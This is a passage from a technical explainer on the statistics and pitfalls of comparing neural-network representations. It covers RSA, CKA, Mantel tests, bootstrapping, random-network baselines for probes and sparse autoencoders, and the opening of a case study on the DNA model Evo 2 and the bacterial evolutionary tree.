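If the researcher had shuffled the six tree distances freely, as if they were independent, there would have been 720 arrangements, four of them with a score of 0.97. That gives *p* = 0.006, which is 15 times too small. Most of those arrangements, such as one that puts A close to B and B close to C but A far from C, can't be produced by relabeling the species on this tree.

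Nili and colleagues say that the test needs at least seven inputs, because six allow only 720 relabellings, and their software requires 20. Twenty inputs allow too many relabellings to test them all, so researchers use a random sample of several thousand.

Even a very small *p*-value shows only that the embeddings and the tree are related somehow. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) calls this a low bar, because physically similar inputs tend to produce similar responses in almost any system.

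The dependence between distances also matters when comparing two theories. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, worked out how errors in the distances vary together and weighted the distances accordingly. Their corrected score was better at identifying the right theory. In its simplest form, the score is the same as linear CKA, which is one reason to prefer CKA to a plain correlation when the theory predicts the actual sizes of the distances.

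### Cross-validated distances

Noise makes distances too large. If two species have the same true embedding, their measured embeddings will still differ a little, and these errors never cancel out because a distance can't be negative.

Noise in a brain scan comes from the scanner and the brain. A network normally produces the same activations every time it is given the same DNA, so its noise comes mainly from the choice of inputs. If an embedding is an average over 50 genes, a different set of 50 would give a slightly different embedding. A species with only ten usable genes would have a noisier embedding, which would make it look further from every other species than it is.

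Cross-validated distances remove this bias. You measure each species twice, on separate sets of genes. Let *x* and *y* be the embeddings of two species from the first set, *x′* and *y′* their embeddings from the second, and *P* the number of activations. Then:

cross-validated distance = Σ(*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)(*x′ᵢ* − *y′ᵢ*) / *P*

This is a squared Euclidean distance, except that it multiplies two independent measurements of the difference instead of squaring one. If the species are identical, the two measurements contain only unrelated errors, so their product is negative about as often as it is positive and averages zero. Some estimates will therefore be negative, and dropping them or rounding them up to zero would bring the bias back.

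However, this estimate is less precise than the ordinary distance. The part of its variance that comes from noise alone is twice as large with two sets of genes, but only 11% larger with ten.

If every species is equally noisy and the errors are independent, the squared distances are all too large by the same amount, so their order is still right on average and rank correlation avoids the problem. Otherwise the noise can look like structure. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated four conditions with no real differences between them, but with slightly correlated noise (0.15) between conditions measured next to each other. They then compared a theory that grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 against one that grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Ordinary distances favoured the first theory in about 77% of the simulations, while cross-validated distances favoured each theory half the time.

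### The noise ceiling

A correlation of 0.75 with the tree could mean that the tree is only part of what shapes the embeddings, or that the embeddings are too noisy for any theory to do better. The noise ceiling helps to distinguish these cases by estimating the score that the correct theory would get, given the noise in the data.

In neuroscience the estimate comes from comparing people who saw the same pictures. For a DNA model, the equivalent might be five copies trained from different random starting points. The method of Nili and colleagues gives two bounds. For the upper bound, you convert the five RDMs to ranks, average them, and correlate each copy's RDM with the average. This is too optimistic, because the average includes the copy itself. For the lower bound, you correlate each copy's RDM with the average of the other four, which is too pessimistic, because an average of only four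 is still noisy.

If each pair of copies correlates at 0.6, for example, the ceiling lies between 0.72 and 0.82. A tree that correlates with the copies at 0.75 on average then fits about as well as any theory could. If it correlates at 0.4, the copies share some structure that the tree doesn't explain, and the researcher should look for what else the copies have learned.

Training five copies of a large model takes a lot of compute. Comparing the RDMs from several separate sets of genes in one model takes less, but the ceiling then applies only to that model.

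A theory that reaches the ceiling isn't necessarily the right one. Another theory with similar distances might reach it too.

### Removing a rival explanation

The embeddings might match the tree only because they reflect k-mer composition, the frequencies of short DNA strings (k letters long), which related species tend to share. Partial correlation estimates how much of the match is left after allowing for a rival like this. The researcher builds a third RDM from the differences in k-mer composition and computes three correlations: *a* between embeddings and tree, *b* between embeddings and k-mers, and *c* between tree and k-mers. Then:

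partial correlation = (*a* − *bc*) / √[(1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²)]

Suppose *a* is 0.80, *b* is 0.85 and *c* is 0.90. The partial correlation is 0.15, so k-mers could account for almost all of the embeddings' apparent match with the tree. If only *c* changed, to 0.50, the partial correlation would be 0.82. K-mers would still match the embeddings as well as before, but they couldn't explain why the embeddings match the tree.

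Neuroscientists use the same technique. *Natural scenes reveal diverse representations of 2D and 3D body pose* controlled for other candidate RDMs before testing whether a given one matched the brain's responses to photographs of people. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a version for comparing two networks, where the rival table contains the similarities between the raw inputs. The method subtracts the best-fitting multiple of the rival table from each network's table, then compares what remains.

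These methods can remove only a rival that someone has thought of and measured. They also assume a straight-line relationship, either between ranks or between the distances themselves, so a rival with a more complicated effect can still produce what looks like evidence for the tree. When the tree and the rival are nearly the same, as in the first example, the answer may depend on a handful of species. Adding species on which the two disagree, such as distant relatives whose genomes happen to have similar composition, helps more than adding more species of the same kind.

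### Resampling the inputs

Researchers use a bootstrap to estimate how much the correlation would change with different species, which the Mantel test doesn't measure. The bootstrap treats the species they have as a stand-in for all the species they might have chosen. From 200 species, they draw 200 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all. They compute the correlation for that sample and repeat the process perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the resulting correlations is an estimate of the uncertainty.

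When a sample contains the same species twice, the distance between the two copies is zero in both tables, whatever the theory. Schütt and colleagues leave such pairs out because including them would make every theory look better than it is.

Skipping this step can lead researchers to wrongly conclude that one theory is better than another. Schütt and colleagues simulated two theories that did equally well over 1,000 inputs, then tested them on a smaller sample of those inputs. Tests that allowed for differences between people, but not for the choice of inputs, falsely detected a difference between the theories in up to 60% of cases. The error rate rose with more people, because the extra data made the tests more sensitive to a difference that existed only in that sample. Bootstrap tests that resampled the inputs kept the error rate below 5%.

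A researcher who wants conclusions about other training runs as well as other species has to resample both. Doing so in the obvious way counts the measurement noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by combining three bootstrap variances, one from resampling only the training runs, one from resampling only the species, and one from resampling both:

corrected variance ≈ 2 × (variance from runs + variance from species) − variance from both

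In simulations, this was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 inputs. For a large DNA model, the inputs can be species, and separately trained copies of the model take the place of people. Forty species are easy to find, but hardly anyone will train such a model 20 times, so most results of this kind apply only to a single network.

The bootstrap also assumes that the inputs are a random sample of the ones that matter. Species in DNA databases aren't a random sample, because biologists have sequenced some groups, such as disease-causing bacteria, far more thoroughly than others. If most of the 200 species came from a few such groups, the bootstrap would give a narrow range that applies only to species sampled the same way, and the correlation for the rest of the tree could be quite different.

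## How representational similarity analysis goes wrong

A correlation between two RDMs can be misleading about what a network has learned, even when it is measured precisely. Scrambled networks can score close to 1, and networks that do exactly the same job can match no better than chance.

### Scrambled networks that look alike

Cui and colleagues showed why RSA and CKA need a correction for the raw inputs, using 20 photographs and the first layer of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. They made two scrambled networks by adding separate random noise to every weight of a trained one, and the CKA between the two was 0.99. They then compared the intact network with a copy trained further on a similar collection of photographs. The CKA was only 0.95, although these two networks should have much more in common than the scrambled pair.

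Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in an early layer whatever the weights are, much as a random projection roughly preserves distances. Both scrambled networks therefore got the same pattern of similarities from the photographs.

After the correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, which is the right order. But 0.43 is still high for networks that should share very little. With only 20 inputs, chance may account for much of it. Both networks also started from the same trained weights, though the heavy noise probably erased most of what they shared. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found the same problem in an untrained network. Its early layers had a fairly high CKA with those of a trained network, although their image filters looked drastically different.

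The correction doesn't work in every layer. Cui and colleagues compared a ResNet trained on one collection of photographs with 50 trained on another, and tested whether each pair matched significantly better than pairs of noise-scrambled networks. In the first of eight blocks of layers, ordinary RSA detected 18% of the trained pairs and corrected RSA detected all of them. From the third block on, neither detected any. Corrected CKA detected every pair in the fourth block, but none after that. Some of these negative results may be correct, since networks trained on different photographs might diverge in their deeper layers.

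In studies of evolution, the correction may also remove the signal the researcher is looking for. Genomes resemble each other largely because species are related, so subtracting the similarities between raw sequences also subtracts much of the tree. The corrected comparison tests whether the network's distances follow the tree more closely than the raw sequences do. A network could use the tree and still fail this stricter test.

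### Networks that do the same job with different RDMs

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth give an example with four artificial neurons whose input is a direction, like a compass bearing. The neurons' preferred directions are spaced 90° apart. Each neuron responds with the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the input, or with zero if that angle is more than 90°. The first neuron's preferred direction, φ, can be any angle.

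With φ at zero, the neurons prefer north, east, south and west. A northward input produces the activations (1, 0, 0, 0) and an eastward one (0, 1, 0, 0), so their similarity in a CKA table is 0. Now turn all four preferred directions clockwise by φ. North produces (cos φ, 0, 0, sin φ) and east produces (sin φ, cos φ, 0, 0), so:

similarity of north and east = sin φ cos φ

This rises from 0 to 0.5 as φ goes from 0° to 45°, then falls back to 0 at 90°, where each neuron has its neighbour's original direction. Opposite directions have a similarity of 0 throughout.

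The turn loses no information. If the input points at angle θ, the first neuron's activation minus the third's is cos(θ − φ), and the second's minus the fourth's is sin(θ − φ). These two differences determine the direction exactly, so a later layer can compute the same outputs for any φ if its weights are adjusted to match.

The RDMs of the two versions differ, though. At 0°, the four compass points are all 1.41 apart, so the distances give no sign of a ring. At 45°, neighbouring points are 1 apart and opposite points are 1.41 apart, which is the order expected for a ring. The CKA between the two versions is 0.82, but this is no better than chance, because any shuffling of the compass points' names in one version also gives 0.82.

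The similarity table stays fixed for all inputs if, and only if, transforming the input has the same effect as rotating or reflecting the whole activation space without stretching it. If *h*(*x*) is the list of activations for input *x*, and *gx* is the transformed input, then:

*h*(*gx*) = *O* *h*(*x*)

Here *O* is an orthogonal matrix, which may depend on the transformation but not on the input. Rotating the input by 90° meets this condition because it only swaps the neurons' roles, but rotating it by 45° doesn't. Engineers can build networks that always satisfy the condition, but most networks don't.

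A practical check is to apply the transformation to every input and recompute the RDM. With DNA, a researcher could run the model on the opposite strands, since each strand determines the other, and see whether the model's match with the tree changes. A big change would mean that the original score depended partly on an arbitrary choice of strand. No change would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the problem might appear only on inputs that weren't tested.

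Networks can also differ in this way without any symmetry in their inputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) followed simple linear networks on a random walk through different solutions to the same task, and the RSA scores of the less constrained solutions fluctuated unpredictably. It concludes that RSA reliably reflects function only when something forces the network into a single similarity table. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that pairs of networks can compute the same function while their CKA tends to zero. RSA and CKA scores both change when a network scales up one feature or duplicates it, even though the next layer can compensate.

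### Easy features crowd out hard ones

Some features account for far more of the activations than others that matter just as much. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two unrelated features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether four other inputs added up to an odd number. The networks learned to output both perfectly on new data.

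*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only around 5%. The networks still used both features. Shifting the activations along the direction associated with the hard feature could flip the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the easy one.

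These percentages have a large effect on an RDM. If the total variance is 1, a balanced yes-or-no feature that explains a share *v* of it adds 4*v* to the squared distance between two inputs that differ on it. The easy feature adds 2, and the hard one adds 0.2. Even if nothing else varied, the squared distances would correlate at 0.995 with a theory based on the easy feature, but at only 0.10 with one based on the hard feature. A researcher who trusted RSA would conclude that the network had barely learned the hard feature, even though the network gets it right every time.

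Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature through different intermediate steps. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted activity related to any combination of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of the training examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in half.

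Representations are not always biased toward easy features, which makes the bias harder to correct for. ResNets trained to name the colour, texture and shape of an object were biased toward shape, which they learned most slowly. On images with three objects and simpler labels, they were biased toward colour and texture instead.

The bias also distorts comparisons between networks. Networks trained on the same pair of hard features looked less like each other than like networks trained only on easy ones. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance made little difference. As Lampinen and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper, this distortion also undermines the noise ceiling. If five copies of a DNA model handled something difficult in five incompatible ways, their disagreement would count as noise. A theory could then reach the ceiling while leaving out something all five copies had learned.

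One remedy is to compare only inputs that have the same value for the dominant feature. In the calculation above, that would raise the hard feature's correlation from 0.10 to 1. This remedy requires knowing the dominant feature, which is often difficult to identify in a real network. A probe trained directly on the hard feature doesn't need this knowledge, so it is worth using one alongside RSA.

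### Different features with the same distances

RSA can also produce the opposite error, a match between networks that rely on completely different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, produced such a match with a single pixel. They trained one network to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories. They then added to each photograph a pixel whose position gave away the category, and trained a second network on the altered photographs. The second network learned to rely entirely on the pixel. It sorted the altered photographs perfectly but did little better than chance when the pixel was removed.

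The researchers chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them resembled the distances between categories in the first network. On photographs with the added pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower for a network whose pixel positions followed a different arrangement, although that network also relied on a pixel.

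Dujmović and colleagues repeated this with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, using small white patches instead of pixels. A network that relied only on the patches matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as one trained on ordinary photographs.

A match like this can arise without anyone fitting the pixels to the brain data. In a further experiment, the researchers placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of the categories. They put pixels for living things closer to each other than to pixels for objects, and they put pixels for faces close together. The resulting networks matched human brain activity as well as normally trained networks did. Any feature that follows the same hierarchy, such as colour or texture, could produce a match in the same way.

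This matters a lot for evolutionary trees, which are hierarchies. Nearly everything that species inherit follows the tree to some extent, so many properties of a genome could produce distances that resemble those on the tree.

Dujmović and colleagues don't show that confounds like these explain any published result. They regard RSA as more useful when one of the two RDMs comes from a clearly stated theory, as it does with a tree. We then know what that RDM represents, but the network's RDM could still reflect any inherited property that produces similar distances.

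Changing the inputs can remove an unidentified confound like this, but collecting more data of the same kind won't. When the researchers removed the pixel, the high score between the first two networks disappeared. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a later paper on the same problem, recommends this kind of experiment. For DNA, a researcher could alter sequences so that a suspected property changes while the evolutionary signal stays the same, and check whether the embeddings change.

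### Outliers and the choice of measure

A single input can ruin a CKA score. Davari and colleagues worked out what happens when you copy a set of activations and move one point in the copy further and further away. If there are *n* inputs, *x* is the point's original position measured from the average, and *D* is the effective number of dimensions that the activations occupy, then the CKA between original and copy approaches:

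‖*x*‖² / (average ‖*x*‖² over all inputs) × √*D* / (*n* − 1)

If one of 10,000 points moves farther and farther away while the others stay in place, the CKA between the original and altered representations falls toward about 0.001, assuming 100 effective dimensions and a point that starts at a typical distance from the average. The point has to move a long way to bring the score that low. Moving a whole category of photographs had a similar effect at much smaller distances. The direction was chosen to keep the categories separate, so one simple classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy while their CKA dropped to nearly zero.

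Davari and colleagues also retrained networks to produce whatever CKA scores they wanted. In one case they made the first and last layers score as very similar, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.4%. In others, the table of scores between layers formed a picture of a Christmas tree or a goblin. Such pictures would not arise by accident, and they accept that many applications may never run into these problems. But they cite earlier work in which researchers mistook a pattern caused by a few dominant images for a property of large networks.

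RSA with rank correlation is much less vulnerable to one outlier. With 200 species, each appears in only 199 of the 19,900 pairwise distances, or 1%, and ranking limits the influence of each distance. A displaced group of species would distort the correlation more. Recomputing the correlation without each species in turn, and then without each major group, is a worthwhile check.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the CKA score approaches 1, even for unrelated random data, as the number of activations grows relative to the number of inputs. For two sets of *p* independent random activations on *n* inputs, the score is roughly *p*/(*p* + *n*), so 4,000 activations and 200 species give about 0.95. A debiased version of CKA, which can be negative, corrects this bias.

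Results also depend on the similarity measure. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) found that variants of CKA gave different outputs on the same data. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), results from linear CKA and from RSA with Spearman's correlation agreed only moderately. A claim that two representations are similar therefore means little unless the measure is specified.

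### Tests against known differences

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compares CKA with two other similarity measures, testing whether each responds to changes that affect what a network can do but not to other changes. Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the activations vary together.

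One test deleted principal components (the directions along which activations vary) from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. A probe for whether a film review was favourable was 80% accurate before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference CKA measured didn't exceed the difference between two ordinary training runs until 97% of the components were gone and the probe's accuracy had fallen to 63%. Procrustes passed that threshold after about 85% of the components were deleted, and PWCCA after about 55%.

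CKA is insensitive because it effectively squares the variances. A component with a tenth of another's variance gets a hundredth of the weight, which makes the problem of easy and hard features worse. PWCCA is too sensitive. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two separately trained copies of BERT than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy.

Ding and colleagues then built larger benchmarks from networks with measured differences in performance. They calculated how well each measure's distances tracked those differences, with 1 as a perfect rank correlation. The language results included these:

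| What varied between networks | Known difference | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and training run | Probe accuracy on film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Components deleted and training run | Probe accuracy on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Final stage of training | Accuracy on sentences that defeat a common shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both stages of training | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
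| Both stages of training | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was the most consistent of the three measures, but the source of the known answer matters more for calibration. All three did well when the answer came from a probe, which can read information that a network doesn't use. They did worse when it came from the network's own behaviour on unfamiliar material, and in the last row of the table they were almost useless. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little between those networks for any measure to detect the difference.

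Later tests haven't produced a clear winner. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, reports that no measure consistently outperformed the others. *ReSi* (2024), a broader benchmark, includes several Procrustes variants and measures based on similarity tables. RSA did poorly in *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (2022), which simulated two brain areas and varied how similarly they responded to certain properties of the stimulus. The RSA scores stayed flat as that similarity changed.

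The bootstrap methods of Schütt and colleagues did well in simulations, but the simulations tested the narrower question of whether researchers can tell which theory's RDM fits best.

### What a high or low correlation justifies

Suppose a DNA model's embeddings correlate strongly with the tree, and the correlation survives both the Mantel test and a correction for other known explanations. The researcher can then conclude that the model arranges these species much as the tree does, in this layer and by this measure of distance. This finding about the activations doesn't show that the model uses the tree, or that another model with the same score works the same way.

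A model may contain the tree and depend on it even when the RSA correlation is far below the noise ceiling, because a feature that accounts for a twentieth of the variance can be essential to the output. So if a probe finds the tree and RSA doesn't, that alone doesn't show that the probe's result is a false positive.

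## Testing tools on networks with nothing to find

A tool that reported an evolutionary tree in every network would pass any test that used only networks that had learned the tree. To measure the tool's false-positive rate, researchers also need networks that haven't learned the tree. An untrained network is the easiest to produce.

A well-known example from neuroscience shows why this matters. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that the standard analysis of the time picked out parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict emotional situations. The analysis tested each small block of the scan separately and didn't correct for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests on pure noise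 will produce about 500.

For an AI counterpart, the paper used the language model BERT with random weights and recorded its average activations for 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in the activations correlated significantly with whether the review was favourable, at the usual 5% threshold. A simple probe also did better than guessing.

Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still keeps information about its input. Each word enters as a fixed list of numbers, and random layers scramble those numbers without erasing which words were there. The probe can learn that the scrambled version of "awful" goes with bad reviews. Whether a hit on a random network counts as an error therefore depends on the claim. Here it would be wrong to claim that BERT learned sentiment, even though the probe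 can predict sentiment from the activations.

### Four ways to be wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four failures that researchers often lump together.

Estimation error comes from limited data or missing corrections. The correlations in the random BERT are an example, and ordinary statistical methods can deal with them.

Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the kind a method allows fits badly. Suppose a network arranges compass directions in a ring, and a researcher looks for a straight-line formula that gives the bearing in degrees. Bearings of 359° and 1° are neighbours on the ring but at opposite ends of the scale, so no such formula will fit well, however much data the researcher collects.

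Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper's example is a tiny network that receives a 0 or a 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. The network still works if you switch off either component, so whichever one you leave on looks like the whole mechanism. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 does help, because the output becomes 1, which an explanation containing only B can't predict. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

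Finally, the measurement may not match the claim, as when someone takes a probe's accuracy as evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects. That inference fails for the shape-counting model described earlier.

Comparisons with random networks help mainly with this last failure. They do little to address non-identifiability, which the paper treats as the most fundamental of the four.

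### Comparing a probe with random networks

The paper's test uses random networks instead of guessing as the baseline. A researcher trains the same probe on the trained network and on many copies with random weights, then computes a *p*-value much as in the Mantel test. The *p*-value is the share of all these networks, including the trained one, on which the probe scores at least as high as it does on the trained one. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, so the result is significant at the 5% level only if the probe scores higher on the trained network than on every random copy. A researcher who runs the test separately at every layer must still correct for the number of layers, or some may appear significant by chance, as happened with the salmon.

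The team tried this with 100 random copies on three kinds of probe. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. At a 5% threshold, this means at least five of the 100 copies did as well as the trained BERT at each layer. BERT may still represent sentiment, but this probe's accuracy isn't evidence that BERT learned to do so in training.

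Only the middle layers do better than the random copies on parts of speech, such as noun or verb. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it was already available from the words.

The third probe used the language model Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and still explained about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and by the end of the network their lead over the random copies was clearly significant. The model had therefore learned some geography, but comparing it only with guessing would have greatly overstated how much its layers added.

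### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar comparison for SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with three untrained versions:

- one with random weights throughout, matched to the trained weights in mean and variance
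- one that kept the trained embeddings and had random weights elsewhere
- the model as it was before its first training step.

They also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every word, so the same word never entered the network the same way twice. This was the control where they expected the method to fail.

The researchers trained SAEs on all of these and sampled 100 features from each. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from passages that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

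A possible reason is that random layers preserve the structure SAEs look for. Suppose the input is a sum of a few active features, *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a list of strengths that are mostly zero and *D* contains each feature's direction. Multiplying by random weights *W* gives:

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

Multiplication changes the features' directions, but the same few features remain active. Real layers do more than multiply, and Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result this preserved sparsity explains.

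The number of different words that activate a feature did distinguish the trained model from the random networks. Features in the trained model responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while those in the random networks still responded to only one or a few.

This supports the main defence of SAEs, made by commenters in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, that the scoring method is to blame. One commenter argued that SAEs on random networks find features for single words, which are the easiest kind to explain and score. The same commenter quoted Anthropic's test of a small random network, in which the team found many single-word features but couldn't make much sense of the others.

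Heap and colleagues print nine sample features from untrained networks, and they fit this account. One responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and Stark Raving Solutions. The automatic explanation was that it represented "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". EleutherAI, the research group whose scoring software the study used, warns that randomly chosen counterexamples are a weak test of whether an explanation is too broad, and suggests using passages that activate similar features instead.

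The defence is convincing about SAEs, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. But anyone who makes this defence concedes that a high average explanation score isn't evidence that a network learned the features.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which stores the direction each feature adds when the SAE rebuilds the activations. One baseline fixed the decoder at random directions, and another fixed the encoder at random values. A "soft-frozen" baseline let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

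These are results for one common SAE design on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of a probe using one feature | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE also got an average explanation score of 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained one.

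Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines "match" trained SAEs. Their main comparison uses the best baseline separately for each measure. Across the models and layers they tested, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the tests could easily have missed real differences.

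The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds, because its directions can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature orthogonal to that starting point. The fully frozen versions are cleaner tests, and they did worse on most measures.

An edit that did nothing would get an editing score of about 0.5, because the score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact, such as which country Paris is in, and how often it leaves other facts alone. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The frozen decoder's 0.55 in the table is only about 0.05 above the score for doing nothing, while 0.72 is about 0.22 above it.

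A test with a known answer gives stronger evidence against the usual measures. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

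Some tools pass a random-network test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a method that looks for concepts in a network's raw activations without training an SAE. It found none of 175 concepts in untrained versions of two models, and 11 in an untrained version of a third. This false-positive rate is low, but the test used only one random network per model.

### What each null model tests

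Random weights are one of several possible null models, and each answers a different question.

| Null model | What it preserves | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Architecture and inputs | Did training produce this result? |
| Random weights with trained embeddings | What the model learned about single words | Did the later layers add anything? |
| Shuffled labels | All the activations | Could the tool get this score by fitting noise? |
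| Shuffled inputs | The words or letters, but not their order | Does the result depend on order? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Some of what the model learned | When in training did the result appear? |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
| SAE with frozen parts | The trained network | Did training the SAE matter? |

A tool can pass one of these tests and fail another. The sentiment probe on the random BERT would probably pass a shuffled-label test, because BERT's activations contain information about the words. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between the words and their sentiment labels, so the probe's accuracy would fall to chance. Only the comparison with other random networks shows that BERT's training wasn't responsible for the probe's accuracy on the real labels.

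A network trained on ordinary text may behave strangely on shuffled text, so a change in a tool's results after shuffling doesn't prove that the tool had detected something about word order. The same concern applies to shuffled DNA.

Partly trained checkpoints are useful because a result that reflects learning should usually get stronger as the model acquires the relevant ability. Checkpoints of an interpretability tool can be used in the same way to test the scores that measure its quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) evaluated SAEs at intervals during their training and found that two standard quality scores fell as training went on, at least in some settings. Anyone relying on those scores in those settings would conclude that an untrained SAE was better than a trained one.

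Retraining the SAE from different random starting points is a useful extra check. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. Features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. A reader couldn't tell from a single training run which features would reappear.

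These null models can't show that a tool has named a feature correctly. If a DNA model learns k-mer composition during training, a probe for the evolutionary tree that actually detects composition will still do better on the trained model than on a random one. The null models also can't resolve non-identifiability. In the network with two copies of the input, an explanation containing only A would score much better than the same explanation applied to random weights.

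Random networks may also be too easy a test, because training creates many patterns that they lack, and a tool might falsely identify one of these as the target concept. A harder test would use a network trained on similar data that lacks the concept.

Tests on null models also can't measure what a tool misses. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, rephrased sentences without changing their meaning and checked whether the same SAE features stayed active. In their largest SAE on GPT-2, common features stayed active about 96% of the time, but rare ones only about 59%. Some of those rare features may respond to wording rather than meaning. A monitor that relied on the others could miss the same content in different words, even if it never raised a false alarm on a random network.

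## The evolutionary tree in the DNA model Evo 2

Evo 2 is a neural network that predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence from the letters before it. The non-profit Arc Institute built it with the chip maker NVIDIA, Goodfire and several universities, and trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), researchers have used the model to estimate the disease risk of mutations and to design viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the 285 viruses tested worked. Knowing what kind of organism a sequence comes from should help predict the next letter, so Evo 2 may well have learned something about how species are related.

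Biologists built the bacterial evolutionary tree in the Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB) by aligning 120 proteins that bacteria have in common and inferring the tree from the differences. Its branch lengths reflect how much the proteins have changed, and a recent version covers about 107,000 bacterial species.

### How Goodfire looked for the tree

In 2025 Goodfire compared this tree with Evo 2's activations for more than 2,400 bacterial species. The procedure had four steps:

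1. Take stretches of 4,000 letters from each genome, covering about 5% of it, and run them through the model.
2. Record the activations at layer 24 of 32, average them over the last 2,000 letters of each stretch, and then average over the stretches. This gives one embedding of 4,096 numbers per species.
3. Link each species to the 27 others whose embeddings are closest to its own by angle.
4. Measure the distance between two species as the shortest route along the links.

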